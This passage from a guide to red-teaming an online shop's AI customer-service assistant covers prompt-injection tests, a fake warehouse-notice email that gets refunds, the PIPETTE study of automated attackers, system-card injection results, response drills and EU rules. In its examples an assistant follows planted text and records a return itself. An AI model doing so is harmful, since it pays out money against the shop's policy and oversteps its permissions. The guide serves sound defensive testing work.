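| Improper refund | Tool checks the order record, pays once per order and only to the original card | Trigger a refund for a parcel that really is lost, although its owner didn't ask |
| Stolen account | Changing an email or delivery address needs a code sent to the old email address | Flood customers with codes, or talk one of them into sharing a code |
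| Customer data | Assistant can open only the current customer's orders; replies go only to the address on the account | Read that customer's data, with access to their mailbox |
| Promise | An employee approves any offer outside the policy | Imply compensation in wording that nobody flags |
| Internal rules | No codes in the system prompt; filter for exact passages | Obtain a paraphrase |

The refund check works only if the assistant cannot change the records that the check reads. If the assistant can mark a return as received, the attacker will have it do that first and then ask for the refund, and the tool will pay. Only the warehouse scanner should be able to record a return.

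The data limits depend on identifying the customer, and an attacker can forge the sender's address on an email. Sending the reply to the address on the account removes most of this risk, because the attacker never receives it.

The remaining problem is false information. In the earlier example of a planted help article, the assistant gave customers the wrong returns address. The shop's software can insert the address and any sum of money from the shop's own records, and block replies in which the model has written either one itself. An attacker could still get the assistant to tell a customer, falsely, that she has no right to return her coat.

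## How do test findings become better defences?

A purple team, in which attackers and defenders work together, responds to each successful attack with an eight-step cycle. It reproduces the attack, identifies the boundary that failed, chooses a control, tests variants, adds a regression test, writes a detection rule, watches the live system, and retests.

Suppose the shop's automated attacker gets a refund for the coat. Its email contains a complaint and a passage formatted as a notice from the shop's warehouse that the coat has been returned.

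### One email through the cycle

On Wednesday morning, the tester sends the email 20 times to a clean copy of the assistant, with the model version and system prompt from the night before. Three runs end in a refund. The tester then removes the parts of the email one at a time. The email still works without the complaint, but without the warehouse notice it fails 20 times in a row, which would happen only about 4% of the time if the success rate were still 15%. The attack probably depends on the notice.

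Next, the team looks for the boundary that failed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack as combining a *source*, through which an outsider influences the system, with a *sink*, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Course slides from UT Austin put a trust boundary between the two. Here the source is the mailbox and the sink is the refund tool. The email filter passed the message, the model treated the notice as genuine, and the tool paid because the order existed and the amount matched. Only the tool was in a good position to compare the claim with the order record.

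The failed boundary can also be far from the model. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a flaw that the security firm Check Point found in ChatGPT. Different accounts run code in separate containers, but all the containers could reach one internal service, where one account could leave text for another account's agent to read. OpenAI closed that route. Training might have made the agent less likely to act on the text, but it wouldn't have separated the accounts.

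OpenAI recommends choosing a control by asking what limits a human employee would have in a similar job. In its example, some customers will inevitably mislead a support worker who can give refunds, so software with fixed rules limits the amount. The shop wouldn't want a new employee to pay for a return that the warehouse had never recorded, so the engineer in charge of the refund tool makes it look up the return and refuse the refund if there is no record.

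Blocking the text of the email would be quicker, but the attacker could reword it. Even a more general filter for fake notices would be hard to build. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. No filter can determine from the email's wording whether a coat is in the warehouse. Blocking the text is reasonable for an afternoon while the engineer repairs the tool.

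On Thursday, the tester writes ten variants that imitate notices from other parts of the business, such as the courier or the payments team. Some are in French, and some arrive through delivery notes. The automated attacker gets up to 64 attempts to revise each one. Nine variants never get a refund, but the tenth gets the assistant to record the return itself, so the tool issues the refund.

Testing with the original email alone would not have revealed that the assistant could write to the return records. The engineer removes that permission, and the tester runs the variants again.

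A *regression test* checks that an old fault hasn't come back. The shop needs two such tests for this finding. One calls the tools directly, tries to record a return with the assistant's credentials, and requests a refund on an unreturned coat. Both calls must fail, but a refund for a genuine return must still go through. This test takes seconds and can run after every change.

The other regression test sends the original email and a few of the most different variants, 30 times each. It counts how often the assistant calls the refund tool, rather than how many refunds go through, because the repaired tool refuses them all. If a new model version calls the tool in 60% of runs instead of 15%, the shop hasn't lost any money, but it now depends more heavily on a single check. Both tests should also run once on the old, faulty version to confirm that they fail there.

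The shop should keep searching for new attacks as well as replaying old ones. OpenAI did both when it tested its GPT-6 Astra model against jailbreaks, reusing those from earlier testing and running new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

The repair also provides a good signal for detecting attacks, because a refused refund call means that something led the assistant to request a payment the policy forbids. If ordinary confusion caused five such calls a day, an alert on every one would be manageable, and it would have a 96% chance of catching someone who sends the original email 20 times. Alerting only after two refusals on the same order would nearly eliminate false alarms, but would catch only 82% of such attackers.

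Once the rule is live, a security employee reads the refused calls each week and passes anything unusual to the tester, who tries the technique on the test copy. A second tester then attacks the repaired system without seeing the earlier emails. The team closes the finding when that retest produces no refund, genuine returns still go through, and the alert fires.

### When more attacks produced a weaker defence

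A model's developer can also train the model on successful attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks produces a stronger model.

The researchers compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) and PISmith from *PISmith* (2026), both trained with rewards for successful attacks. Each attacked two small open models on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then trained copies of the models on each attacker's successful injections, either by having them imitate how they behaved when the data was clean or by rewarding them for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection.

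The final test used 40 different tasks and three attacks that were not used in training. One attack was fixed, and the other two could revise their text about 250 times per task. The worst-case rate is the highest of the three attacks' success rates.

On one of the models, Qwen3-4B, PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. Yet after training with rewards, the model that had practised on PISmith's attacks had a worst-case rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the model that had practised on RL-Hammer's. This table shows how many of 40 tasks were hijacked in each of the four setups, with the researchers' own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, in the last column.

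| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But in two of those three, the defences differed by only one or two tasks, so most of the evidence comes from the first row. On Llama-8B, the collections were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671), so that model is a poor test of whether a larger collection helps. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, rightly treats the result as a stress test on known weak spots, because simple attacks had already broken all 40 tasks on the undefended Qwen3-4B.

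The researchers think the attackers repeated themselves. Rewarding an attacker for each success does little to move it away from a trick that works. PISmith encourages varied output, but less so once attacks succeed often enough. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding differences in wording, but their attacker earned the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE-Red gets an additional reward for new strategies. One language model describes how each successful injection works, and a program condenses the descriptions into a dictionary of up to 32 strategies. Another model then rates how fully the dictionary explains the next injection. The extra reward is

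$$r_{\text{new}} = \Phi\,(1-E)$$

where Φ is 1 if the injection succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E runs from 0, for a strategy missing from the dictionary, to 1, for one that it fully explains. Rewording an old trick therefore earns almost nothing. The researchers also used E to rate how well each attacker's collection explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 and PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60.

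PIPETTE-Red collected even more attacks than PISmith (8,299 on Qwen3-4B), and its attacks produced the strongest defence in every row, so a large collection does no harm in itself. Repetition is a plausible explanation for PISmith's result, but He and colleagues don't claim it is the only one. The collections also differed in how the attackers sampled them, and nobody has compared the ratings with human judgement.

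Training also affected how useful the models were. The undefended Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of 97 ordinary tasks. It completed 54.6% after reward-based training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 60.8% after the same training on PISmith's. The PISmith-trained model was therefore more useful than the RL-Hammer one, but also easier to hijack. Llama-8B fell from 40.2% to between 15% and 30% after training on these two attack collections. A defence that makes an agent give up more often can look safer than it is, because an agent that stops early can't carry out the attacker's request either.

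PIPETTE's training method is meant to prevent this. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest data contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether the action serves the user's request. During training, the method also scores each token by how much more likely it is under a prompt to ignore the injection than under a prompt to obey it. The resulting Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, three more than the original model. Adaptive attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 hard tasks on the three models tested this way, though the program writing them used a model with only four billion parameters. A stronger attacker might do much better, as one did in Google's swarm tests.

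The shop can make a similar mistake by adding five hundred rewordings of the warehouse notice to its regression tests, which would make them more expensive to run and add very little information. The shop should group its findings by technique and by the boundary that failed, then keep a few quite different examples from each group.

### OpenAI's cycle for Atlas, and what came after

In December 2025, OpenAI described a cycle of automated attacks and retraining for its Atlas browser agent. The cycle prioritised attacks that still succeeded. All Atlas users already had the retrained agent when OpenAI made the announcement. OpenAI also said it could copy techniques from real attackers and run them through the same cycle. It published no success rates, so the announcement is better evidence of how a developer can organise this work than of how effective the work is.

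OpenAI has since discontinued the browser and moved agent browsing into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working.

OpenAI has also put more public emphasis on limits outside the model. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a setting that switches off functions an attacker could use to extract data. For example, the setting restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, and administrators can choose which connected apps and actions to allow. A month later, in the post that recommends limits like those on a human support worker, OpenAI said most of the attacks on ChatGPT it knew of fail because the model is trained to refuse them. For the others, a separate check detects when information from the conversation is about to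 go to a third party, and either asks the user whether to send it or blocks it.

Testers also need to attack fixed limits. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that Check Point bypassed Lockdown Mode using pop-up windows that escaped its restrictions, and OpenAI had to patch the flaw.

### What the developer can retrain and what the shop can change

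In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found injections that copy themselves from one simulated agent to another, through emails and files that the agents write. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports two kinds of response. OpenAI plans to train future models against this behaviour, while outside commentators advise enterprises to limit which agents can write and send. Most findings divide in a similar way:

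| Part of the system | What the model's developer can do | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to planted instructions | Retrain the model | Choose another model or version |
| Text in the context | Train the model to respect marked boundaries | Decide which emails, articles and fields to include |
| Tools and permissions | Train the model to use tools cautiously | Remove a tool, narrow its access or add a check |
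| Business records | Nothing | Decide who can change them |
| Monitoring | Look for attacks across many customers | Look for refunds and account changes that break its policy |

The shop should report the warehouse email to its model supplier, with the model version and the success rate, but it should repair the refund tool without waiting for a retrained model.

### Testing the alert, the stop and the repair of damage

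When a control blocks an attack, the tester doesn't learn whether the shop would have noticed a successful one. To find out, the tester runs a drill in which an attack appears to succeed. The engineer switches off the refund check on the test copy, and the tester obtains refunds for fictional customers. The alerts go to the employees on duty who would normally receive them. Management knows about the drill, but these employees don't.

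The tester records when the first improper refund goes out, when an alert fires, when somebody reads it and when the assistant stops paying. If refunds worth v go out at a rate of r per hour, the loss before the stop is roughly

$$L = r\,v\,(T_{\text{alert}} + T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{stop}})$$

Suppose an attacker gets six £120 refunds an hour. The alert fires after 20 minutes, an employee reads it two hours later, and switching off the tool takes another ten minutes. The attack lasts 2.5 hours and costs the shop £1,800. Firing the alert after one minute would save about £230, while reading it within 15 minutes would save £1,260. A shop that measured only whether the alert fired might spend its money on the wrong improvement.

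The drill should also show which actions the switch stops. Closing the assistant's chat window may leave emails in a queue, and a payment service may still carry out refunds it accepted earlier. The tester should press the switch while work is in progress, then check that no further refunds or replies go out. Cancelling the assistant's credentials is a useful backup in case the switch fails. Incoming mail should then go to an employee, so that customers still get an answer.

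Finally, the tester tries to undo the damage. A payment service may be able to cancel a refund on the same day but not a week later. Staff can restore an account's email address from a snapshot, but they can't take back a customer's private data after it reaches a stranger. For each harm, the shop should record whether it fully reversed the damage and how long that took. An action that nobody can reverse needs stronger prevention, since even a quick alert comes too late.

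Automation can shorten response times. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI systems at OpenAI now sort almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them. OpenAI is connecting some alerts to limited automatic responses, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions. It advises other organisations to start with read-only scans and alert reviews, and add automatic actions later.

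At the shop, software could pause refunds after the third refused call on one order, since an employee can easily undo a pause. Closing a customer's account should remain a person's decision. The tester should attack this arrangement too. An attacker might trigger the pause to block honest customers' refunds, so pausing one order is safer than pausing the whole tool. If a language model sorts the alerts, the attacker's text may also reach that model.

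### When to test again, and when to release

Repeating the full test after every change would cost too much, so the shop should match the retest to the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a supplier replaces a product | Normal cases, all regression tests, and an adaptive attack on the twelve high-consequence cases |
| New system prompt or filter | Normal cases, all regression tests, and an adaptive attack on the refund cases |
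| New tool or wider permission | Direct tool calls, the script that assumes a fully deceived model, and new scenarios for the harm the tool could do |
| New data source or message field | The retrieval check, then all six technique classes through the new channel |
| Real attack or newly published technique | The attack itself, then variants |
| Three months without a change | Half a day of fresh attacks and one response drill |

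Atlas is an example of a replaced product. OpenAI planned to give users about 30 days' notice, and TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* advised companies to include a security review in the move. A company can complete that review in a month if it already has its scenarios and regression tests, but it would struggle if it had to write them all from scratch.

Suppliers sometimes change a model without announcing it. If the supplier allows it, the shop should set a fixed model version and move to a new one only after testing. Otherwise, it can run a small set of regression tests every night and look for a sudden change in the results.

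The shop also has to decide in advance which results would prevent a release, because the decision is harder to make fairly a day before the launch. These thresholds are examples, based on the four severity levels in the test plan:

| Severity and example | Condition for release | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: a stranger can obtain refunds or take over accounts | No success by direct calls, within 64 revised attempts or in 300 repeats; otherwise release without that tool | Nobody |
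| High: a planted article sends parcels to a false address | A repair that has passed its retest | Heads of security and customer service together |
| Medium: the assistant promises a small voucher | A 95% upper limit below 10%, or a repair due within 30 days | Head of customer service |
| Low: the assistant paraphrases its internal rules | A written record | Product manager |

An exception should have an expiry date. Otherwise a temporary risk can easily become permanent.

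Every finding also needs one named owner with the authority to make the repair. For the warehouse email, that is the engineer in charge of the refund tool. The tester can't be the owner because they can't change the tool. But the tester decides whether the retest passed, so that the engineer isn't judging their own repair.

### Finding flaws or reducing permissions

With a fixed budget, the shop could spend money on more test attacks or on limiting what the assistant can do. Suppose the assistant can issue refunds of up to £200 without approval. Lowering the limit to £50 would send perhaps 20 more refunds a week to an employee, at five minutes each. Those 100 minutes of work a week would cut the shop's maximum loss on any single unapproved refund by three quarters, even for attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas another week of testing couldn't guarantee that reduction.

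There are still two good reasons to spend money on tests. First, permissions are useful, and cutting them without evidence may remove the wrong ones. Lockdown Mode, for example, disables live browsing, agent functions and file downloads, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. Second, tests find mistakes in the limits themselves. After the shop had added a refund check, a test found that the assistant could record its own return. Without that test, the shop would have believed it was safe.

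The easiest permission cuts should come first, because they need no attack to justify them. If the assistant never needs to see more than one customer's orders at a time, the engineer can remove its wider access on the first day, so the tester won't waste time demonstrating an obvious problem. After that, each finding helps show which of the remaining permissions are worth the risk.

For 20 working days shared between the tester and the engineer, the shop might start like this:

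| Work | Days |
|---|---|
| List permissions and remove unnecessary ones | 3 |
| Search for attacks | 5 |
| Repair flaws, add regression tests and write alerts | 8 |
| Run response drills | 2 |
| Retest | 2 |

This split is a judgement, and the first cycle will probably show that some of it is wrong. If serious findings remain unrepaired after the five days of attacks, the shop should spend its next free days on repairs, since more attacks would only add to the backlog. If the engineer has fixed everything and a second tester still finds new routes to a refund, the shop should spend more time looking for attacks. If several findings depend on the same permission, removing it may take less work than repairing them one by one.

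## What evidence should buyers, auditors and regulators ask for?

Suppose the shop buys a ready-made assistant instead of building its own, and the supplier advertises that the product withstood 5,000 attacks. That figure could describe fifty wordings of one request, each sent a hundred times through the chat window to a model without a refund tool. It could also describe 5,000 attempts by an adaptive attacker on the complete product. The shop would learn almost nothing from the first test about attacks that arrive through its mailbox.

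To tell them apart, the shop needs a report with nine pieces of information:

| What the report states | Example for the shop's assistant |
|---|---|
| System version | Model, system prompt, filters and tools on the day of the test, and any other model that may answer instead |
| Entry channels | Email, chat, delivery notes and help articles, but not attachments |
| Attacker's knowledge | Had the system prompt; saw replies but not tool calls |
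| Techniques covered | All six classes, with attempts and successes for each |
| Attempt budget | 64 revised attempts per scenario, then 300 repeats of the closest text |
| Success rule | A refund that broke the policy, according to the payment records |
| Active controls | One result with every control on, another with the email filter off |
| Effect on normal work | Three of 200 genuine returns went to an employee unnecessarily |
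| Unresolved findings | Customers can still obtain a paraphrase of the internal rules; owner and repair date |

A supplier can provide all of this without revealing a working attack. If any of it is missing, the shop should ask for it before drawing conclusions from the success rate.

### Reading a system card

A company that rents a model can start with its *system card*, the developer's description of the model and its safety tests. VentureBeat credited Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 with separating injection results by type of work, unlike other developers' cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, does the same.

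Most of its injection results come in two versions, with and without Anthropic's safeguards against injection. The main safeguard is a *probe* that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. For web browsing, Anthropic also switched on a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
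| Attacks from public contests | 15 | 1.0% chance of a success | No figure |
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 31 of 40 scenarios broken | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The 1.0% comes from Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,804 attacks, which it chose from its contests because they worked well across different models. The figure for the coding scenarios alone was 0.3%, but a stronger version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, succeeded in 36 of 40 coding scenarios with the safeguards on. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 1.0% as the result of a test against more than 1,800 attacks.

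Neither result is a forecast of real attacks, because Gray Swan had trained Shade on the 40 scenarios it then attacked. Anthropic considers this a highly permissive test, since real attackers don't usually know the target system and risk detection if they keep trying.

The probes also look more useful when counting attempts rather than scenarios. They cut the stronger attacker's successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still broke 36 of the 38 scenarios it had broken without them. The attempt count is more relevant to an organisation that can detect and block an attacker early, while the scenario count is more relevant where nobody would notice 200 emails.

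The coding results also depend on which model answered. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that look for hacking requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the requests it kept may have been easier to resist. But a buyer who saw only the number of broken scenarios would probably blame Fable 5.1 for attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8. The safeguard against hacking requests had made the system more vulnerable to these attacks, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

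The zero success rate for web browsing attacks also needs some caution, because testers developed the attacks against an older model and then applied them to Fable 5.1. The result doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who adapts to them. Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes in 110 scenarios puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 3%.

The card does fairly well against the nine items. It gives the model version, the attempt budgets and the active safeguards, and describes how much practice the attackers had. It also corrects an error in earlier cards, which labelled some runs "without thinking" even though they had used the model's extended reasoning. Without this correction, a buyer could not have interpreted those runs correctly.

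The injection results don't include a breakdown by technique or show how often the probes and the classifier interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic describes the remaining browser attacks as low in severity and says it is working on them, but doesn't say when they will be fixed. A company choosing a model should ask about all three, especially the interruptions, because detectors in other tests stopped agents from finishing a large share of their ordinary tasks.

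### Scores that are hard to compare

Two figures from the same benchmark can come from different tests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted a July result for Claude Opus 5 of 2.0% within 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 5 had become weaker, because the September results include nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and they count answers from the older models that take over some requests. A buyer who compared one model's July figure with another's September figure could easily rank them wrongly.

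Comparing results between developers is even harder. In the results that Schneier quoted, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within 15 attempts, ten times that of Opus 5. But Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. The large gap probably reflects a real difference between the models, though the exact size of that difference is uncertain.

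Test results for one attack route may not hold for another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found low failure rates for direct injection, but higher rates when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. A company whose AI system reads email from the public needs the failure rates for attacks through outside content.

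The type of work can also affect the choice of model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. Haiku did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. The shop's assistant never does that, so the cheaper model may be good enough.

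Buyers should also check whether a safety score measures injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models compared. A single score for "resistance to attack" would hide that difference.

All these results go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1 came out. The documents can change too. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, partly to explain that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A buyer should therefore record the document's date along with the model version.

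### What a company still has to test

Of these results, the one for tool use on Gray Swan's benchmark is closest to the shop's situation. Attacks on Fable 5.1 had a 0.0% success rate within 15 attempts, which makes it a sensible candidate. But the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and its scenarios didn't include the shop's delivery notes or return records.

The shop also needs to know which safeguards come with the service it rents. Anthropic runs its probes in many of its own products, but a company that connects the model to its own software should ask whether the probes run there too.

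If the shop buys a finished assistant, the supplier can test the standard product but not the permissions the shop gives it. The contract should allow the shop to attack a test copy, require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, and specify who repairs each kind of flaw. If the shop couldn't attack a test copy, it would have to rely on its refund tool being similar to somebody else's.

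### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its main testing duties on *providers*. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

Article 15 covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as tampering with training data or sending inputs that cause mistakes. The general duty would also cover a job application with planted text that changes the applicant's ranking, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection.

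However, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity without setting an acceptable attack success rate or number of attempts. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how feasible the requirements are, partly to inform those standards and methods. Until the standards are settled, two providers could run very different tests and both claim to comply.

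The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. Under Anthropic's compliance framework, for example, outside evaluators' findings contribute to decisions about releasing a model. These tests concern large-scale harms, so a model can pass them all and still be easy to manipulate into issuing an unjustified refund.

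The shop's assistant probably falls under neither article, because customer service isn't among the high-risk uses and the shop didn't train the model. If the shop built a recruitment assistant around the same rented model, the shop would be the provider of a high-risk system, and Article 15 would apply to the shop rather than to the model's developer.

If the shop bought a finished recruitment assistant, the seller would normally be the provider. As the deployer, the shop would have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. The shop could later become the provider itself, for instance by substantially modifying the system. A company should get legal advice before adding new tools to a high-risk product.

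### Voluntary standards and certificates

In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards institute NIST is voluntary. In 2025, NIST proposed sets of security controls for AI systems, including agents. NIST's centre for AI standards and the UK AI Security Institute both contributed to Gray Swan's benchmark. Buyers therefore have a test with some government involvement, but no official pass mark.

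ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that is also voluntary, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that the organisation has a process for dealing with AI risks, but not how well a particular assistant resists prompt injection. ISO and IEC have also worked on a technical specification for AI red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, which is closer to what a buyer of security tests needs.

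Under the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, government agencies "must" test their safety measures, including with harmful inputs, but only "should" carry out red teaming. An agency could meet the mandatory requirement without hiring anyone to attack its system as an adversary would.

AIUC-1 is a private certification scheme for AI agents. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it covers risks that existing certifications do not, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. Its promoters call it a "SOC 2 for AI agents", after a widely used type of audit report on how service companies protect data.

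AIUC-1's *Security* lists quarterly third-party red teaming against injection, jailbreaks and poisoned data, as well as monitoring for injection patterns and filtering inputs in real time. The Cloud Security Alliance's description also includes access controls and protection against data leaks. According to Sensiba, an audit firm that sells certification services, certification starts with defining the product and combines a governance review with technical evaluation and adversarial testing.

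If the supplier obtained its certificate for an assistant that answers questions, the certificate is weak evidence about the same assistant with a refund tool. The shop should therefore ask for the definition of the certified product and the latest test report, and compare the tools covered by the report with those its own assistant uses.

### When an audit becomes a checklist

A supplier can meet any fixed requirement without improving security. It could run "quarterly red teaming" by replaying the same list of attacks every three months, and its results would improve as its developers learned the list. Similarly, it could meet a requirement to filter inputs with a filter like the one Chen and colleagues tested, which did little against a persistent attacker.

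There is still a reasonable case for fixed requirements. Many buyers have nobody who can judge a red-team report, and a supplier that has never hired an outside tester will probably learn something from its first outside test. Zeltser expects new certifications to earn credibility through repeated scrutiny, and thinks the value of AIUC-1 will depend on its structure, governance and market acceptance.

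The most convincing evidence for a certification scheme would be fewer incidents at certified companies than at similar companies without a certificate. This comparison would be difficult because few injection incidents become public. Certified companies may also monitor their systems more closely and discover more attacks, which would make them look worse. But careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, which would make the scheme look better than it is. A buyer shouldn't assume that a certificate reduces losses by any particular amount.

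Auditors can reduce the checklist problem by checking results as well as documents. An auditor could choose ten of the shop's 42 test cases at random and compare each reported outcome with the saved emails, tool calls and payment records. If the report were wrong about eight of the 42, this check would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one error. The auditor could also pick a finding that the shop has closed and ask a new tester to attack the repair.

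A regulator can collect information that no single company has. Suppose twenty shops rent the same model, and after an update each sees a few more refused refund calls than usual. Each shop might dismiss the increase as chance. If they reported these near misses in a common format, with the model version and the entry channel, the regulator could see the pattern and ask the model's developer to investigate before a shop lost money.
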